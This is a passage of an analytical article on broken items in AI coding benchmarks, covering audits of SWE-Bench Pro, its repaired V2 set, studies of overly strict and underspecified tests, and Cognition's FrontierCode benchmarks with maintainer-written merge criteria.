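In one review, AI agents with access to the project ran tests and studied the failed attempts. They examined each item several times, and a researcher made the final decision, which was that 200 items (27%) were broken. In the other review, five experienced engineers judged each item. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis, and they found 249 broken items (34%). OpenAI describes four kinds of flaw:

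| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce a detail of the implementation that the description doesn't mention | False reject |
| Underspecified description | The tests check a requirement that a model can't reasonably infer | False reject |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False accept |
| Misleading description | The description contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behavior | False reject |

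One Open Library item has a misleading description. It asks for a function that prints entries from a table of contents, and its example has one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden test expects two spaces, so a model that follows the example fails.

The engineers and the agents agreed on the category of flaw in 74% of cases. They differed most on weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

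OpenAI's estimate could be too low or too high. Nobody reviewed the 445 items that the filter passed, so the count leaves out any flaws in them. But the engineers saw only flagged items, which may have made them too quick to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged items would have shown how often they called a sound item broken.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in which coding benchmarks people use. In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from the projects' history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) reports that the change raised OpenAI's agent from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But the benchmark's makers later confirmed that many items were faulty, so OpenAI's interest can't be the main explanation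 for its findings.

### How a model can pass a broken item

The best model had already passed 587 of the 731 items (80.3%). By the engineers' count, only 482 items were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. This means that having 30% broken items doesn't limit the maximum score to 70%, as it would if no correct solution could pass a broken item.

Weak tests explain some of these passes because they accept incomplete work. But the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in only about 69 items. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 items with a different main problem. The same calculation with the agents' figures gives at least 26.

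Some correct solutions can still pass a strict test. If the test requires a particular order for a list, a model that happens to produce that order passes. A model can also guess an unstated name from the project's naming habits, or have memorized it in training. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that AI companies themselves acknowledge possible memorization. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 notes evidence of it next to the SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic's page for Claude Opus 4.7 has a footnote about items that its memorization checks flagged.

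For example, if 30% of the items were broken, a model that solved 95% of the sound items and 45% of the broken ones would score 80% overall. A score above the supposed maximum therefore shows that "broken" items are often unfair or unreliable rather than impossible, but it doesn't prove that the audit was wrong.

### The makers' repair

In October 2026 Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI released a revised public set. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that they repaired 391 items and removed 89, leaving 642. They counted each item once, under its main fault:

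| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description leaves out | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Grading scripts or environment can decide the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The first three rows cover roughly the same flaws as OpenAI's four categories. They add up to 190 items, or 26%, which is close to the 27% that OpenAI's agents found. The full 480 items are 66% of the benchmark, but their old verdicts weren't necessarily wrong, because many of the changes to grading scripts only limited which tests run, to avoid crashes and timeouts.

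To find the faults, Dan and colleagues had a language model compare each description with the tests and the reference solution. They also ran four combinations of model and agent software on every item, and had another model read each failure and judge whether the agent or the item caused it. This review of failures flagged 54 items, 39 of which the comparison had missed. Some faults are hard to see until a capable model writes a reasonable solution that fails the tests.

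One of these items concerns a tool that lists the applications installed on a computer. The description said that if an application's name is unreadable, the tool should use the name of its folder. Two of the agents therefore reported `Sample.app`, but the test expects `Sample`. No agent had solved this item before the engineers added to the description that the tool should drop the `.app` ending. After that change, all five systems that Dan and colleagues checked solved it.

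The engineers' rule for such repairs was that the description must mention any behavior a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution produces it. If a test depended on how the developers happened to write their code, the engineers removed the item, because explaining the test would have given away the solution.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original item nor the reference solution, then wrote a program from the revised description. The repair was kept only if that program passed the hidden tests. This is a better check than running the reference solution, which contains whatever the description leaves out. But it shows only that one engineer's reading of the description passes the tests, and another engineer might reasonably read it differently. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the whole review.

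They wrote no new tests for the 33 items whose tests check too little. One item required a cache, which stores results for later use, but its tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stores anything would pass. Generated tests greatly raised precision for contest problems in HardTests and might have saved some of these items.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired set, all but four items, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems tested, solved 87.2%. Some of the rise since July comes from newer models rather than the repairs. But the scores show that false rejects are now rare, at least for solutions like those Claude Opus 5 writes. They provide less evidence about false accepts.

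Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard items, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. These items separate some models that did about equally well on the other 591. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the hard items and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30. An item counted as hard if at least two of five model families had failed it. If Gemini was one of the five, the selection favored items it had failed, which would make it look worse than it is.

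### Names that the description leaves out

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how much unstated details affect results on another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, which grades agents on 98 development milestones. Ding's audit is a program that reads the tests without running them. It lists every name, file path and fixed value that a test depends on, and checks whether the description states it or a developer could infer it. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the dependencies it flagged were real problems, and it found 92.9% of the real problems.

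The audit found that 25 of the 98 milestones have at least one test that depends on a name or path that the description neither states nor implies. A single missing name can break several tests because compilers process related files together. When Ding withheld one hidden name at a time from reference solutions, the tests for that part of the code no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. The pylint item from OpenAI's February audit failed in much the same way.

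In 35 published runs, agents passed 19.4% of the time on parts of the code with a hidden name, compared with 51.6% on similar parts without one. The audit had classed these hidden names as impossible to infer. Some of the passes will be cases the audit misclassified, but in others the agent may have remembered the name. Ding did find that the affected tests favor agents that reproduce the original developers' names.

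Removing the affected tests barely changed the agents' ranking, although it shifted their scores within individual projects. This makes sense if a hidden name lowers most agents' scores about equally.

Ding also audited four other benchmarks. The problem affected at least a third of the items in benchmarks whose descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summary of the change, but almost none in benchmarks where people had screened the items or written them to match their tests.

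Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for a wider range of overly strict tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each item's description and tests to check whether any reasonable correct solution would fail. An item counted as too strict only if both models flagged it. Among items that earlier reviews had classified, this method flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones.

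The method flagged 23% of all items in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the original public SWE-Bench Pro. The 35% figure may be too low, because the method caught only 78% of the known faulty items in SWE-Bench Pro. If false alarms are as rare there as in SWE-bench Verified, correcting for missed items and false alarms gives about 42%.

That is well above OpenAI's 30%, although OpenAI counted weak tests too. The definition explains much of the difference. Aggarwal and Hu told the models to flag an item if they could describe one reasonable solution that fails, even if most developers would write something else. In one Django item, for example, the task is to stop a date field from crashing when it receives a huge year. The test requires the field to return exactly `0-0-0`. A patch that returns the submitted values would also stop the crash but would fail the test.

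To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the SWE-bench Verified tests flagged as too strict, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed. The new tests still had to reject the unrepaired project and accept the reference solution. Of the rerun patches, 61% passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through, and when they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Some of the loosened tests are clearly too weak, such as one for pylint that would accept a patch using the wrong directory.

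If all the patches that now pass were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 items, and 28 of them would change rank. This is compatible with Ding's finding that the ranking is robust, because the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified are so close together that gains differing by up to 27 items, or 5.4 percentage points, easily change their order. Ding also removed the same tests for every agent, while Aggarwal and Hu gave each submission extra credit for its own patches, some of them wrong. Faulty tests are therefore a serious problem when comparing neighbors on a leaderboard, but matter little when one agent is much stronger than the other.

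### FrontierCode

Adding every missing detail to the description makes grading fairer, but it also removes part of a programmer's job from the test. A developer who gets a short request has to work out which files it affects and what the project's maintainers would accept. FrontierCode is meant to measure this ability. The benchmark comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent called Devin.

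*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's first version, which has 150 items from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the items and spent more than 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. The maintainers wrote criteria for whether they would merge a patch into their project, not only whether it passes tests.

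Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that fails them. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets, including ones that wouldn't stop a merge, such as readability.

Unit tests check whether the patch works, and automatic limits check whether it changes files it should have left alone. If the model writes its own tests, FrontierCode runs them on the old version of the project, where they should fail. A language model judges qualities such as style. On complex items, a language model can also edit the unit tests to fit the patch. If the original test calls `larger` and the patch names the same function `maximum`, the edited test calls `maximum`. This avoids many false rejections without giving away names in the task description, but an editing mistake could produce a wrong verdict.

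Lu and colleagues also test their criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, and by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails. They report an 81% reduction in false accepts compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere they describe the 81% as the reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

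### What a blocking criterion can demand

One item asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings to the error output, and for the project to use it for every warning. Some warnings have several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 used `LOG_WARNING` for the first line and printed the others directly to the error output:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The maintainer wanted one call for the whole message:

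```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, but the first fails a blocking criterion and scores zero. Lu and colleagues explain that a later change to `LOG_WARNING`, such as sending warnings to a file, would split the message in two. This is a good reason to prefer the second version, but it may not justify giving the first a zero, since a maintainer could request the change in review and the author could make it in a minute.

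FrontierCode treats this as something a good programmer should infer, though in an ordinary benchmark it would look like an overly strict test. Whether this expectation is fair depends on how many experienced developers would agree with it. The best way to find out would be to have a second maintainer of the same project write blocking criteria independently.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also tests more for thoroughness. For example, if the description reports a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, a model should fix both. In 80% of the items, the reference solution differs from the one that the project merged, often because Cognition found special cases that the merged one handled wrongly.

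These are some of the scores in the October announcement:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, unlike scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

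The new version also separates models better, widening the gap between the best and worst in the table from 11 points to 28. Harder tasks are one reason, but the items also have 43% more blocking criteria, which lowers scores even if each criterion is no harder than before. If a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion, it meets all of them 70% of the time when there are seven and 60% of the time when there are ten. More criteria also make it more likely that at least one is wrong, as with tests in a longer suite.

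Criteria written by maintainers cover problems that unit tests miss, such as needless changes and code that is hard to maintain. METR's study of passing patches that maintainers wouldn't merge suggests that these problems matter in practice.

Others can't easily reproduce the scores. Cognition keeps the items private to prevent contamination, although it lets companies have their models tested. The verdicts also depend partly on a language model, which may judge the same patch differently next time. When Aggarwal and Hu repeated their own test with the same models and instructions, the verdict changed for 6 of 138 items. A unit test normally gives the same result each time, and anyone who has it can check why a patch failed.

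Outsiders also can't check whether Cognition's interests have affected the choice of items or the weights of the criteria. The company says that its experience with Devin shaped its view of what models still do badly. That experience may give it useful insight or bias it towards the problems its product tries to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page about the earlier version, is labelled "Not enough info". That seems right to me because, although the method is careful, most of the evidence that it works comes from the company that built it.

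### Publishing an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes that makers of such benchmarks should not publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. Alongside the scores, they would publish how they reviewed the items, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, how they guarded against leaks, and how uncertain the scores are. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report a separate score for it. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for instance, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its private test, Expert-SWE, but disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how anyone checked it.

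OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro would not meet this standard either, because OpenAI published its conclusions without the verdict on each item. This affected *One to More, More to One* (2026), which describes a method for training coding agents. The paper removed 113 items from SWE-Bench Pro to get more reliable scores, but it removed an item only if someone had published evidence about that specific item. The evidence came from another public audit for 112 of the items and from OpenAI's audit for one.

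Evaluators can use the 618 remaining items to compute the kind of second score Ganhotra suggests. A model's lead that disappears on this cleaner set probably depended on faulty items. If the lead stays the same, the faults matter less, though both scores could still include memorized solutions.

Publishing every hidden requirement may let future models train on the list and pass without understanding the task. For a public benchmark, it is better to add the requirements to the descriptions, as Dan and colleagues did. For a private one such as FrontierCode, an outside reviewer could check a random sample of items and graded patches and publish the error rates without revealing the items.
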